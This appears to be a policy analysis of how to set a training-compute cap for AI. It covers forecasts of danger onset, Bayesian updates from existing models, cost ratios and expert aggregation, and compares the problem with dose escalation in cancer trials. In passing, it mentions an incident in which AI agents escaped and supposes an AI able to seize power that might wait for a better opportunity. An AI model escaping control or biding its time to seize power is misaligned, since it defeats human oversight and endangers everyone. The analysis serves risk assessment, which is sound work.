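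MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, which would bring Cotra's median down to about 10^32 FLOP by now. That is ten thousand times the centre of the illustrative curve, but the cap shouldn't necessarily be higher, because Cotra's anchors span seventeen orders of magnitude. A normal curve centred at 10^32 with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude has its 10th percentile at 10^26.9 FLOP, somewhat above the illustrative curve's 10^26.1. Its 1st percentile is 10^22.7, far below the illustrative curve's 10^24.5. So the forecast with the higher median gives a higher cap when R is 9 and a much lower one when R is 99. Forecasters usually headline their medians, which are little help in setting a cap when the cost ratio is high.

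#### Starting from scaling laws

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's "direct approach", also from 2023, uses a language model's prediction error instead of a comparison with the brain. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of one. Its error can't fall below a certain floor, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap between the error and the floor determines how much text an ideal judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, the model can write papers as well as a person. The compute used to train it is then only an upper bound on what the task requires, because there may be ways to get the same ability with less compute.

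The compute estimate depends heavily on how long a text must pass as human. Under DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between the model's text and human text by about 30%, so doubling the length that passes takes about a hundred times the compute. An ideal judge who wants to be 90% sure needs about 500 tokens to identify a model trained with 10^35 FLOP. Raising that to 5,000 tokens would take about 10^41.5 FLOP. Real judges are worse than ideal ones, but how much worse is a guess. If they need ten times as much text, the compute required for 5,000 tokens falls by a factor of about 10^6.5, to 10^35 FLOP.

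The bound may also be far too loose to guide a cap. At 10^27 FLOP, the formula predicts that the ideal judge will succeed after about 30 tokens, yet models trained with roughly that much compute can probably break into a hardened network.

MIRI holds that scaling laws cannot be used to estimate the dangerous amount of compute, partly because someone would first have to connect prediction error to an ability that matters. One possible connection is the ability to produce text indistinguishable from human writing. Another is to show that error or compute tracks scores on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, but it is notoriously hard to ensure that a benchmark reflects what models can do outside the test. The other obstacle is that algorithms and data keep changing. This obstacle might go away during a halt that had stopped their improvement, and MIRI thinks solid predictions could then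 become possible.

#### Starting from benchmark trends

The AI Futures Project believes that benchmarks now provide better evidence about the compute requirement than the brain does. Its AI Futures Model uses estimates by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of each AI model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. The AI Futures Model extends the trend in time horizons to the point where AI could replace a company's coding staff, and uses the compute at that point as the requirement. It counts better algorithms as extra compute.

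The choice of that point is a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asks whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years. The forecast depends just as much on the shape of the trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers an eight-parameter alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. It points out that one of those 33, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

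The AI Futures Project's forecasts also show how much estimates can depend on modelling choices. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its April 2025 model did. Most of the shift came from changes to the model rather than new data about AI.

A cap is set in FLOP, so the dates in these forecasts have to be converted to compute. At the end of 2025, Lifland's forecast had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The largest known training run at the time had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, it reaches about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2027 and 2 × 10^31 by mid-2032. These figures are rough estimates of the 10th and 50th percentiles of the compute requirement, and the project did not publish them. The conversion assumes that training compute keeps growing at the same rate, while the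 project expects growth to slow. It also gives the compute needed with the methods of 2027 or 2032. Reaching the same abilities with 2025 methods would take more compute, perhaps much more, since most of the progress in the project's simulations comes from software.

### Evidence from existing models

The largest existing models provide another kind of evidence, because people can see whether they have caused a catastrophe. Using this evidence requires an estimate of their training compute. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

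Estimates for newer models are less certain. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* shows how to calculate such a figure. About 200,000 H100 chips can perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second at low numerical precision, and three months at 40% of that speed comes to 1.3 × 10^27. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive said this of GPT-6 Astra. If these were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and ran for as long, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^27. The 10^27 in the running example is therefore a reasonable round number for late 2026.

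The most capable model is not always the one with the most training compute. GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI chose to expand post-training (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*).

#### If the frontier is certainly safe

Suppose first that the absence of a catastrophe proves every level up to the frontier safe. Call the frontier G. All the probability below G then disappears, and the rest grows in proportion so that it still adds up to 100%. For a cap C above the frontier, the new probability that danger begins below it is

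F_new(C) = (F(C) − F(G)) / (1 − F(G))

On the illustrative curve F(G) is 0.2525. With R = 99 the critical fractile is 0.01, so the rule requires

F(C) = 0.2525 + 0.01 × 0.7475 = 0.2600

which gives a cap of about 1.08 × 10^27 FLOP, 8% above the frontier. Without the evidence, the same cost ratio gave 3 × 10^24, so the evidence raises the cap more than three hundredfold. A higher cost ratio makes hardly any further difference. Even with R at a million, the cap cannot fall below 10^27, because nothing below that level carries any risk.

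#### If danger could have gone unnoticed

Danger could begin below the frontier without having caused a catastrophe yet. Let q be the probability of seeing no catastrophe so far if it does. If danger begins above the frontier, that probability is 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of seeing no catastrophe under it, then rescales so the results sum to 1.

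Before accounting for the evidence, the chance that danger begins below the frontier is 0.2525, and the chance that it begins above is 0.7475. Multiplying the first figure by q = 0.1 reduces it to 0.0253, while the second stays the same. Dividing 0.0253 by the new total, 0.7728, gives a 3.3% chance that danger begins below the frontier, down from 25%.

That is still more than the 1% that R = 99 allows, so the cap has to be lower than the frontier. For a cap C below G the updated probability is

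F_new(C) = q F(C) / (q F(G) + 1 − F(G))

Setting this to 0.01 gives F(C) = 0.01 × 0.7728 / 0.1 = 0.077. The original curve reaches that probability at about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A 10% chance of having missed the danger therefore makes the cap about fifteen times lower than it would be with no such chance.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of q. These are applications of Bayes' rule to the illustrative curve, not published estimates.

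| Chance that danger would have gone unnoticed (q) | Chance that danger begins below the frontier | Cap with R = 9 | Cap with R = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.1 × 10^27 | 1.08 × 10^27 |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 2.1 × 10^27 | 1.05 × 10^27 |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.7 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^25 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 4 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^24 |
| 1 (no evidence at all) | 25% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^24 |

Setting q to 0.1 makes little difference when the cost ratio R is 9, but when R is 99 it determines whether the cap is above or below the compute used to train existing models. At q = 0.1, the cap crosses that level when R is about 30.

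#### How likely it is that danger would go unnoticed

MIRI believes that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but recommends a cap far below the compute used to train them. Under the percentile rule, such a low cap is easier to justify when the evidence of safety is uncertain, and MIRI doubts that evidence for several reasons. Tests may not reflect how models behave in the real world, testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and few tests cover how a model interacts with other systems. MIRI also expects algorithms to improve before any agreement takes effect.

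Cyberattacks partly test whether a dangerous ability would cause visible harm. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, even though models were becoming able to break into hardened networks. A dangerous ability can evidently exist for a while without affecting ordinary people noticeably, because safeguards work, because attackers are slow to adopt new tools, or because they target companies. For this kind of harm, a q of 0.1 looks too low. An AI system seizing power would be impossible to miss, but a system capable of it might not have an opportunity yet, or might wait for a better one.

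The record also includes the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. It was not a catastrophe, but it is more likely if danger begins near the present frontier than if it begins far beyond it, so treating it as "nothing happened" discards information.

Danger that began well below the frontier would have had longer to become apparent, which is a reason to doubt a high q, the chance we would have missed it. Suppose q is 0.1 for danger that begins right at the frontier and falls tenfold for each tenfold reduction in the compute at which danger begins. The cap for R = 99 then returns almost exactly to the frontier. It differs from 7 × 10^25 only because of how q varies with compute, so a single overall figure for q is not enough.

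However, this reasoning must be about current methods. Millions of people using an old model trained with 10^25 FLOP for years is only weak evidence about what a skilled developer could build with the same compute today. Existing models also show only what their developers happened to build, which may fall short of the best that was possible. Both considerations raise q.

A further objection applies to catastrophes that would kill everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people can only observe a history in which they survived, so the absence of past extinctions leads them to underestimate the risk. Taken to the extreme, this argument would put q at 1 for extinction. Other philosophers reply that survival is still evidence against the danger, because it was less likely if the danger was real. The dispute matters less for models that could cause a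 catastrophe later but haven't yet, since people would be there to observe them either way.

### What the same evidence does to the hazard rate

If the frontier G is certainly safe, the hazard rate above it, f(C) / (1 − F(C)), does not change, because the update divides both f(C) and 1 − F(C) by 1 − F(G). At 10^27 FLOP, it is still about 28% per tenfold increase in compute.

The percentile rule, by contrast, permits more risk each time the frontier proves safe. With R = 99, that is another 1%, measured from the new frontier. If developers trained up to each new cap, found nothing wrong and asked for a recalculation, they would get from 10^27 to 10^28 in about forty rounds. The chance that danger begins somewhere in that range is one in three.

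Whether that is reckless depends on the loss. If losses grow with the size of the overshoot and any danger is visible immediately, each round risks only a very small overshoot, and developers can stop as soon as they see it. Small steps don't help if the first crossing causes the whole loss, and in that case the hazard-rate condition with L = 100 implies staying at the frontier.

Imperfect evidence also leaves the hazard rate above the frontier unchanged, but some risk remains below it. This is the case of delayed effects that Liski and Salanié raised. With q = 0.1 and L = 100, the condition gives a cap of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 7 × 10^25 from the percentile rule. Under either kind of loss, the argument for a cap below existing models depends on how far one trusts their apparent safety.

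### Combining experts who disagree

There is no expert consensus to rely on. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for automating every occupation. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. Anyone collecting estimates for a cap should therefore ask each expert both "How likely is it that 10^26 FLOP is enough?" and "At what compute level is the chance 10%?", and have the expert resolve any conflict between the answers.

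Two common ways to combine the resulting curves are to average the experts' probabilities at each level of compute and to average their percentiles, for example by taking the midpoint between two experts' 10th percentiles on the log scale. When experts disagree strongly, the results differ most in the tails.

Suppose one expert's curve is centred at 10^26 FLOP and another's at 10^30, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Averaging their percentiles and averaging their probabilities both give a median of 10^28. Averaging percentiles gives a single bell curve as narrow as each expert's own, and with R = 99 the cap is 10^25.7. Averaging probabilities gives a curve with two peaks, with half the probability coming from the first expert's curve, and the cap is 10^23.9, lower by a factor of about fifty. With R = 9, the caps are 10^26.7 and 10^25.2 respectively.

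Averaging probabilities makes sense if one expert may be right and the other wrong, but averaging percentiles makes more sense if they share roughly the same view and differ through small errors of judgement. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that averaging percentiles produces narrower curves and can perform better. Averaging probabilities can produce a curve that is too wide even when each expert's curve is about right.

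For compute caps, averaging forecasters' probabilities seems a better default than taking the midpoint of their compute estimates. Forecasters who start from the brain and those who start from benchmark trends disagree about how AI works, and the truth need not be halfway between them. A midpoint would discount one expert's warning that a low level of compute could be dangerous because another expert is confident that it is safe.

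The drawback is that a single extreme view can determine the cap. If a panel has fifty equally weighted experts and one is certain that danger begins below 10^24 FLOP, that expert adds 2 percentage points to the combined probability of danger below that level. With R = 99, this puts the cap below 10^24 FLOP whatever the other forty-nine believe. Whoever picks the panel then has more influence over the cap than most of the experts on it. Giving more weight to experts who have done well on related questions with known answers would reduce this problem, though none of those questions closely resembles the question of how much compute is dangerous.

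### Overconfidence in the tails

People are especially bad at estimating extreme percentiles. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should contain the true answer 98% of the time. About 43% of the true answers fell outside. Feedback helped, but the students still missed far more than 2% of the time. These were general-knowledge questions, so the exact figure doesn't apply to AI. But if a forecaster gives a 1st percentile for the amount of compute at which danger begins, the chance that danger begins below it is probably more than 1%.

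A 1st-percentile estimate is also nearly impossible to check. If a forecaster's 1st percentiles are accurate, the true value should fall below them about once in a hundred forecasts, so it takes hundreds of resolved forecasts to tell that forecaster from a slightly overconfident one. There are no resolved forecasts of the compute needed to reach danger.

Some forecasters widen their curves by hand to allow for errors in their models. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, Lifland moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, while Kokotajlo added probability at both ends. When the cost ratio is high, the cap depends on the early end of the curve, so stretching only the late end does not make the cap safer.

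How much a wider curve changes the cap depends on the evidence from existing models. Suppose the standard deviation of the illustrative curve should be 2.25 tenfold steps instead of 1.5. Without evidence from the frontier, the cap for R = 99 falls from 10^24.5 to 10^22.8 FLOP, a factor of about 55. If the frontier is certainly safe, the cap barely moves, from 1.08 × 10^27 to 1.10 × 10^27, because the update has removed the lower part of the curve, where overconfidence had affected the cap. With q = 0.1, the cap falls from 7 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^24. A regulator with limited research time would therefore often learn more from studying whether today's largest models are really safe than from collecting more forecasts.

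## Estimating the ratio of the two costs

The percentile rule also requires the cost ratio R, which compares the cost of setting the cap another factor of ten too high with the cost of setting it another factor of ten too low. Arguments for caution usually compare everything humanity could lose with everything AI could bring. Using that comparison in place of R can make the cap much too high or much too low.

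### Why totals give the wrong percentile

Suppose human civilisation is worth 200 units, and AI could add 10 units, spread evenly over ten tenfold steps of safe compute. A cap one step too low gives up 1 unit, while a cap one step too high loses the 200 units only if a catastrophe follows. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, the expected loss from a cap one step too high is 100 units, so R is 100 and the cap belongs at the 1st percentile. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 4 units, so R is 4 and the cap belongs at the 20th percentile. On the illustrative curve, these caps are 10^24.5 and 10^26.7 FLOP. Using the ratio of the totals, which is 20, would wrongly put the cap at the 4.8th percentile, or 10^25.5 FLOP, in both cases.

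The same distinction applies to pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI development. In its main scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if developers race, 6.7% if they all pause for 24 months, and 2.3% if they pause for 36. The longer pause lowers the risk by about 78 percentage points, but its last year accounts for only 4.4 of them. A government deciding whether to add that year should weigh its cost against the 4.4 points.

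For a compute cap, the marginal comparison comes to

R = pL / (bT)

Here p is the chance that a cap set ten times too high leads to catastrophe, and L is the loss if it does, in years of present consumption. A further tenfold increase in safe compute would raise yearly consumption by a fraction b, and people go without that gain for T years. The formula and the values of R below extend published work on AI risk, which contains no calculation of R for compute caps.

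If a cap is too high but no catastrophe follows, people still get the benefit of the extra compute. Subtracting this benefit lowers R by 1 − p, which matters when R is small. If the result is negative, crossing danger onset is worth the risk, and there is no reason for a cap.

### What a cap that is too low gives up

The most direct evidence on the value of a step comes from an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time per task by 6.3%. In an earlier experiment with translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the reduction was 12.3%.

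Merali estimates that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade, and attributes 56% of recent gains to compute and the rest to better algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold seven times in a decade. If we count only the share due to compute, each tenfold increase adds about 1.6% to output. This rough conversion gives a starting value for b.

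Existing models already supply much of the benefit. In Merali's experiment, access to any AI raised workers' base earnings per minute by 81%, far more than another tenfold increase in training compute would add. MIRI's draft agreement would keep that gain and leaves room for exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

However, the experiment may understate what larger models could do. Participants used a chat window with few tools. The models' own work improved with more compute, but the work people produced with their help did not, apparently because users accepted results that were good enough. Models that work alone would avoid that limit. The benefits could also be very uneven, with one increase in compute bringing a cure for a major disease and the next bringing little.

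Economists mostly expect moderate gains. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast was for US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in standard medium-run forecasts. The economists gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, growth would reach 3.5% by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). AI has advanced so quickly since then that 14% may be too low. These forecasts cover the effects of all AI progress, so the value of one tenfold step is only part of the added growth.

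#### Lost for good or only delayed

A cap may delay a benefit without destroying it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, delaying a steady benefit by ten years loses about 26% of its present value. R is therefore almost four times as high for a ten-year cap as for a permanent one.

Better algorithms shorten the wait if the cap stays fixed. For example, if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, developers make up for a missing tenfold step in about two years. But the same progress lowers danger onset, and if the government lowers the cap to match, capabilities stay where they were. How long people go without the benefit then depends mainly on how long it takes to make more capable models safe.

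A cap meant to be temporary could become permanent. This is a serious objection to any cap, but it affects R only if a lower cap is more likely to become permanent than a higher one. A lower cap may also cost more to enforce, give developers more reason to defect, and slow safety research that needs capable models. Each of these effects would lower R.

### What a cap that is too high risks

The expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability times the average loss if it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this formula doesn't give either number, and that putting a value on humanity's future requires explicit ethical choices.

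Published probabilities range widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the AI Futures Project's example figure of 75%, a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for an AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. The last two account for the possibility that nobody ever trains a dangerous model, whereas p, the probability needed for R, is the chance of catastrophe once a model has crossed danger onset.

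Suppose someone puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 10% and the chance that developers will cross danger onset at 25%. If catastrophe can only happen by crossing it, this person must believe that crossing has a 40% chance of causing one. Using 10% for p would double-count the chance that danger is far away, because the curve for danger onset already includes it.

The AI Futures Project's 75% is closer to the figure needed for R. It covers a period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Gan models this as an 18-month period in which a company's compute grows eightfold, nearly one tenfold step. If danger begins with automated software engineering, p is about 75%. The match is only approximate, because the eightfold growth is in a company's total compute and much of the progress comes from AI speeding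 up research.

Gan also separates two kinds of risk that can build up after danger begins. The risk from having a dangerous model in the world grows with time, while the risk from advancing to a more capable model grows with the size of the advance. In Gan's main scenario, a large overshoot is much worse than a small one, because only a quarter of the cumulative hazard falls in the first half of the rise in capability. If development stopped halfway and the danger ended there, the chance of catastrophe would be about 29%.

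#### Putting a value on lives

US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates that this is about 180 times average yearly consumption per person. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person.

Jones then asks how much a selfish population should spend on reducing the risk. He assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade. He also assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best spending level is 15.8% of GDP every year. In ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1%, though in a third of them it was zero because the risk was very small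 or spending did little to reduce it.

The model does not include the benefits lost by slowing AI, so it gives a value for L but not for R. If L is 180, p is 10%, and people lose a benefit of 1.6% of consumption for ten years, R is about 110. If each step raised consumption by 15% instead, R would be about 11. The size of the benefit matters as much as the probability of catastrophe, but people debating caps discuss it much less.

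### Growth against extinction

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones weighs faster growth directly against the risk of extinction. Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the historical US rate, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Jones describes the 1% figure as made up.

A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. If another year of AI carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, the expected loss of life is at first worth 6% of a year's consumption. The year also adds 10% in growth, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain from growth. If the yearly risk is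 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the beginning, and it is best never to start.

When to stop using the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is equally valuable. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best period of use is then 40 years, which brings a one-in-three chance of extinction and a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, the best period is only 4.5 years, with a 4% risk and a 57% rise. At that γ, the value that consumption can give a person's life has a maximum, and the average American is already at six sevenths of it.

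A second model in the same paper has a single, immediate risk of extinction and allows AI to reduce death rates as well. Let U0 be the value of the future without the AI, and U1 its value if the AI works safely. Using the AI is worthwhile when the risk is below

(U1 − U0) / U1 = 1 / (1 + R), where R = U0 / (U1 − U0)

This has the same form as the critical fractile, with R as the loss from extinction divided by the entire gain from AI.

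| Assumptions in Jones's model | Highest acceptable risk | Implied R for the whole gain |
|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1, growth of 10% | 35% | 1.9 |
| γ = 2, growth of 10% | 4.9% | 19 |
| γ = 3, growth of 10% | 1.9% | 52 |
| γ = 2, infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 13 |
| γ = 2, growth of 10%, death rates halved | 29% | 2.4 |

Even infinite consumption hardly changes the acceptable risk when γ is 2, but halving death rates raises it about sixfold, because additional years of life do not lose value the way additional consumption does.

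These values of R are ratios of total costs, so they are too low for setting a cap. Suppose the gain came in ten equal steps and overshooting by one step meant certain extinction. When γ is 2, R for a single step would then be about 190 instead of 19, and the cap would belong near the 0.5th percentile.

Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added both this option and growth from other sources. After correcting an error in the code, Houlden found that a pause is best in some cases.

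### Lives lost to delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence can be as deadly as rushing it. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years.

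On these assumptions, an immediate launch of superintelligence raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If people could expect to live only 60 more years after a successful launch, the limit would be 33%.

The right comparison for a cap is between launching now and launching somewhat later. Bostrom's calculation compares launching now with never launching, so his 97% is the wrong critical fractile for a cap. Using it would make R only 0.03 and put the cap at the 97th percentile of danger onset.

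At the recent growth rate, a cap one tenfold step too low delays progress by about a year and a half. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies during each year of delay and loses 1,400 years of life, which averages 35 years across the population. People live one year while they wait, so the net loss is 34 years per person for each year of delay, or about 51 years for a year and a half. If a cap one step too high kills everyone, and a better cap would eventually have led to safe superintelligence, each person loses about 1,400 years.

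The ratio, R, is about 27, which puts the cap at the 3.5th percentile. Bostrom's assumptions therefore make R nearly a thousand times as high at the margin as for the all-or-nothing choice. Someone who thought superintelligence could never become safe would count only the 40 remaining years as lost, and R would be below 1.

When Bostrom's model includes the option to wait, waiting is also often the best choice. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best delay for different starting risks. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. At a starting risk of 1%, it is best to launch immediately. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards very capable AI and then being ready to pause before deploying it widely.

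The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year, but he notes that about 170,000 people die each day, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population a year. The constant rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but most deaths come later, as today's young people grow old. With the actual death rate, R rises from 27 to nearly 100.

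In the basic model, discounting does not change R, because it reduces the cost of a short delay and the cost of extinction by the same proportion. But it lowers R if superintelligence also makes life better, because impatient people mind waiting for the improvement. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, a 3% discount rate lowers R from about 27 to 17.

R also varies from person to person. People who are old or seriously ill have less to lose from a catastrophe and may not survive a delay, so their R is lower. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk for growth than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A government that prioritizes the worst off would therefore tend to choose a higher cap.

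### Whether future generations count

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people alive today, and of its assumptions this one lowers R the most. His 2003 paper, by contrast, concluded that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, objects that the 2026 paper argues for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

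Extinction would prevent all future lives, while a short delay would do little harm to people born after it. If future people together count a hundred times as much as everyone alive now, R is about a hundred times as high. Jones finds that including just one future generation, the same size as the present population, raises the best level of spending on AI safety from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Yet counting future people can favour taking risks. In Jones's model of an AI that brings infinite consumption, placing more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2 and death rates stay the same. If AI also halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones compares using AI with never using it, so without AI all future generations would miss out on longer lives. If a cap only delays those benefits, future generations receive them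 anyway, and counting those generations raises R.

The value of the future depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that the risk of extinction works like a discount rate. Someone who expects humanity to die out soon for other reasons has less to protect, so they should use a lower R.

A government can justify some caution without settling these questions. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to future generations. They also warn that an argument based on the vast number of future people would require sacrifices from the present generation too extreme for democratic governments to adopt as policy.

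### The case for a high ratio and the case for a modest one

One argument for a very high R is that extinction caused by too high a cap is permanent, whereas a government can later raise a cap that was too low. The losses from caution may also be modest. Gan studies a policy in which a company uses all its compute for safety research for a year, then follows its usual development path. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Even if safety research is about 30% less productive than in the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan does not convert services and lives into one unit, but the policy would be worthwhile even if a catastrophe were only as bad as losing a fifth of the value of those five years of services.

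The case for a modest R is that deaths during a delay are irreversible too. If AI could prevent most of them, a cap that is too low also kills people, just as a catastrophe would. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. This argument is strongest for those who think an overshoot would probably be survivable and larger models would soon extend lives. It is much weaker if the main benefit of larger models is faster office work.

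The table applies the marginal method to these views, including the small correction for benefits when no catastrophe follows. The first two rows use Jones's value of life, and the other three measure losses in years of life.

| Assumptions | R and percentile if p = 10% | R and percentile if p = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Each step adds 1.6% to consumption; people miss it for ten years | 110 (0.9th) | 840 (0.1th) |
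| Each step adds 15% to consumption; people miss it for ten years | 11 (8th) | 90 (1.1th) |
| Only people alive today count; lives of 1,400 years; 2.5% die each year of delay | 1.8 (35th) | 20 (5th) |
| The same, with the actual death rate of about 0.8% | 9 (10th) | 73 (1.4th) |
| 2.5% death rate, with future people counting 100 times as much as present people | 280 (0.4th) | 2,100 (0.05th) |

If losses have no upper limit or are fat-tailed, their average may be infinite, in which case R has no usable value. For catastrophes that cause their whole loss at the first crossing, the hazard-rate condition applies instead.

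On the illustrative curve, before allowing for evidence from existing models, the caps in the table run from about 10^23 to 10^27.4 FLOP. Much of that range comes from disagreement about facts. With p at 75%, R differs by a factor of nine between the first two rows only because the assumed benefit of a step differs, and experiments could narrow that gap. But experiments can't determine how much future people should count, so a government that proposes a cap should state its judgement on that question openly.

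## How drug trials, fisheries and flood defences choose a percentile

Regulators in other fields also have to set limits before anyone knows where harm begins. In cancer trials and US fisheries, they usually choose an acceptable probability of exceeding the safe level and leave the cost ratio unstated. Dutch mathematicians working on flood defences in the 1950s instead estimated the costs and calculated the acceptable probability from them.

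### Cancer trials

Doctors run a phase I cancer trial to find the highest dose of a new drug that patients can tolerate. This maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose at which a chosen share of patients, often a third, would have a severe side effect. Doctors choose a smaller share if the side effects are life-threatening and a larger one if they are reversible. A dose that is too low is also bad for patients, because most have advanced cancer and few other options, and some do benefit from treatment. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 460 trials in which about one patient in ten responded to treatment.

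*Cancer phase I clinical trials* (Babb, Rogatko and Zacks, 1998) introduced escalation with overdose control, a method that raises doses towards the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) as fast as it can while holding the predicted share of overdosed patients to a chosen value, α. The first patient gets a dose that doctors believe is safe. After each result, the method uses Bayes' rule to update the probability distribution for the MTD, and the next patient gets the dose at the α-percentile of that distribution.

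This dose minimizes an asymmetric loss, as Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, point out. If x is the dose and γ is the MTD, the loss is

α(γ − x) for an underdose, and (1 − α)(x − γ) for an overdose.

The cost ratio is therefore (1 − α)/α, as for a compute cap. A common choice of α is 0.25, which treats each milligram of overdose as three times as bad as a milligram of underdose. For example, the recent cancer trial in *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437* allowed a dose only if the risk of overdosing was below 25%. Tighiouart and Rogatko suggest that the ratio could be a basis for choosing α, but they explain the α of 0.3 in one of their own trials only as a compromise between the drug's benefits and side effects.

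That trial, at the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia in 1999, tested doses between 60 and 600 milligrams per square metre of body surface. The designers treated every MTD in this range as equally likely, so the 30th percentile was 222 milligrams, but they chose 60 as the starting dose. After treating 33 patients, they had a median estimate of 328 milligrams for the MTD, but the 95% interval still ran from about 160 to 536, more than a threefold range.

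#### Raising the percentile during a trial

The Fox Chase doctors raised α in small steps from 0.3 to 0.5. Babb and Rogatko had suggested a similar increase from 0.25 to 0.5, according to *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017). The usual reason for starting low is that uncertainty is greatest at the start of a trial, when a dose far above the MTD is most likely.

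Under the loss function above, however, this is no reason to change α. As the distribution narrows, any percentile moves closer to the median even if α stays fixed. Raising α to 0.5 by the end of the trial means treating an overdose as no worse than an underdose at that point.

The practice makes more sense if harm grows faster than the overdose. Large overdoses then matter most, and they become rarer as the distribution narrows, so the best percentile rises. The same reasoning would apply to a compute cap if damage grew faster than the overshoot. The best percentile for the cap would then be lower while people know little about where danger begins, and would rise as they learn more.

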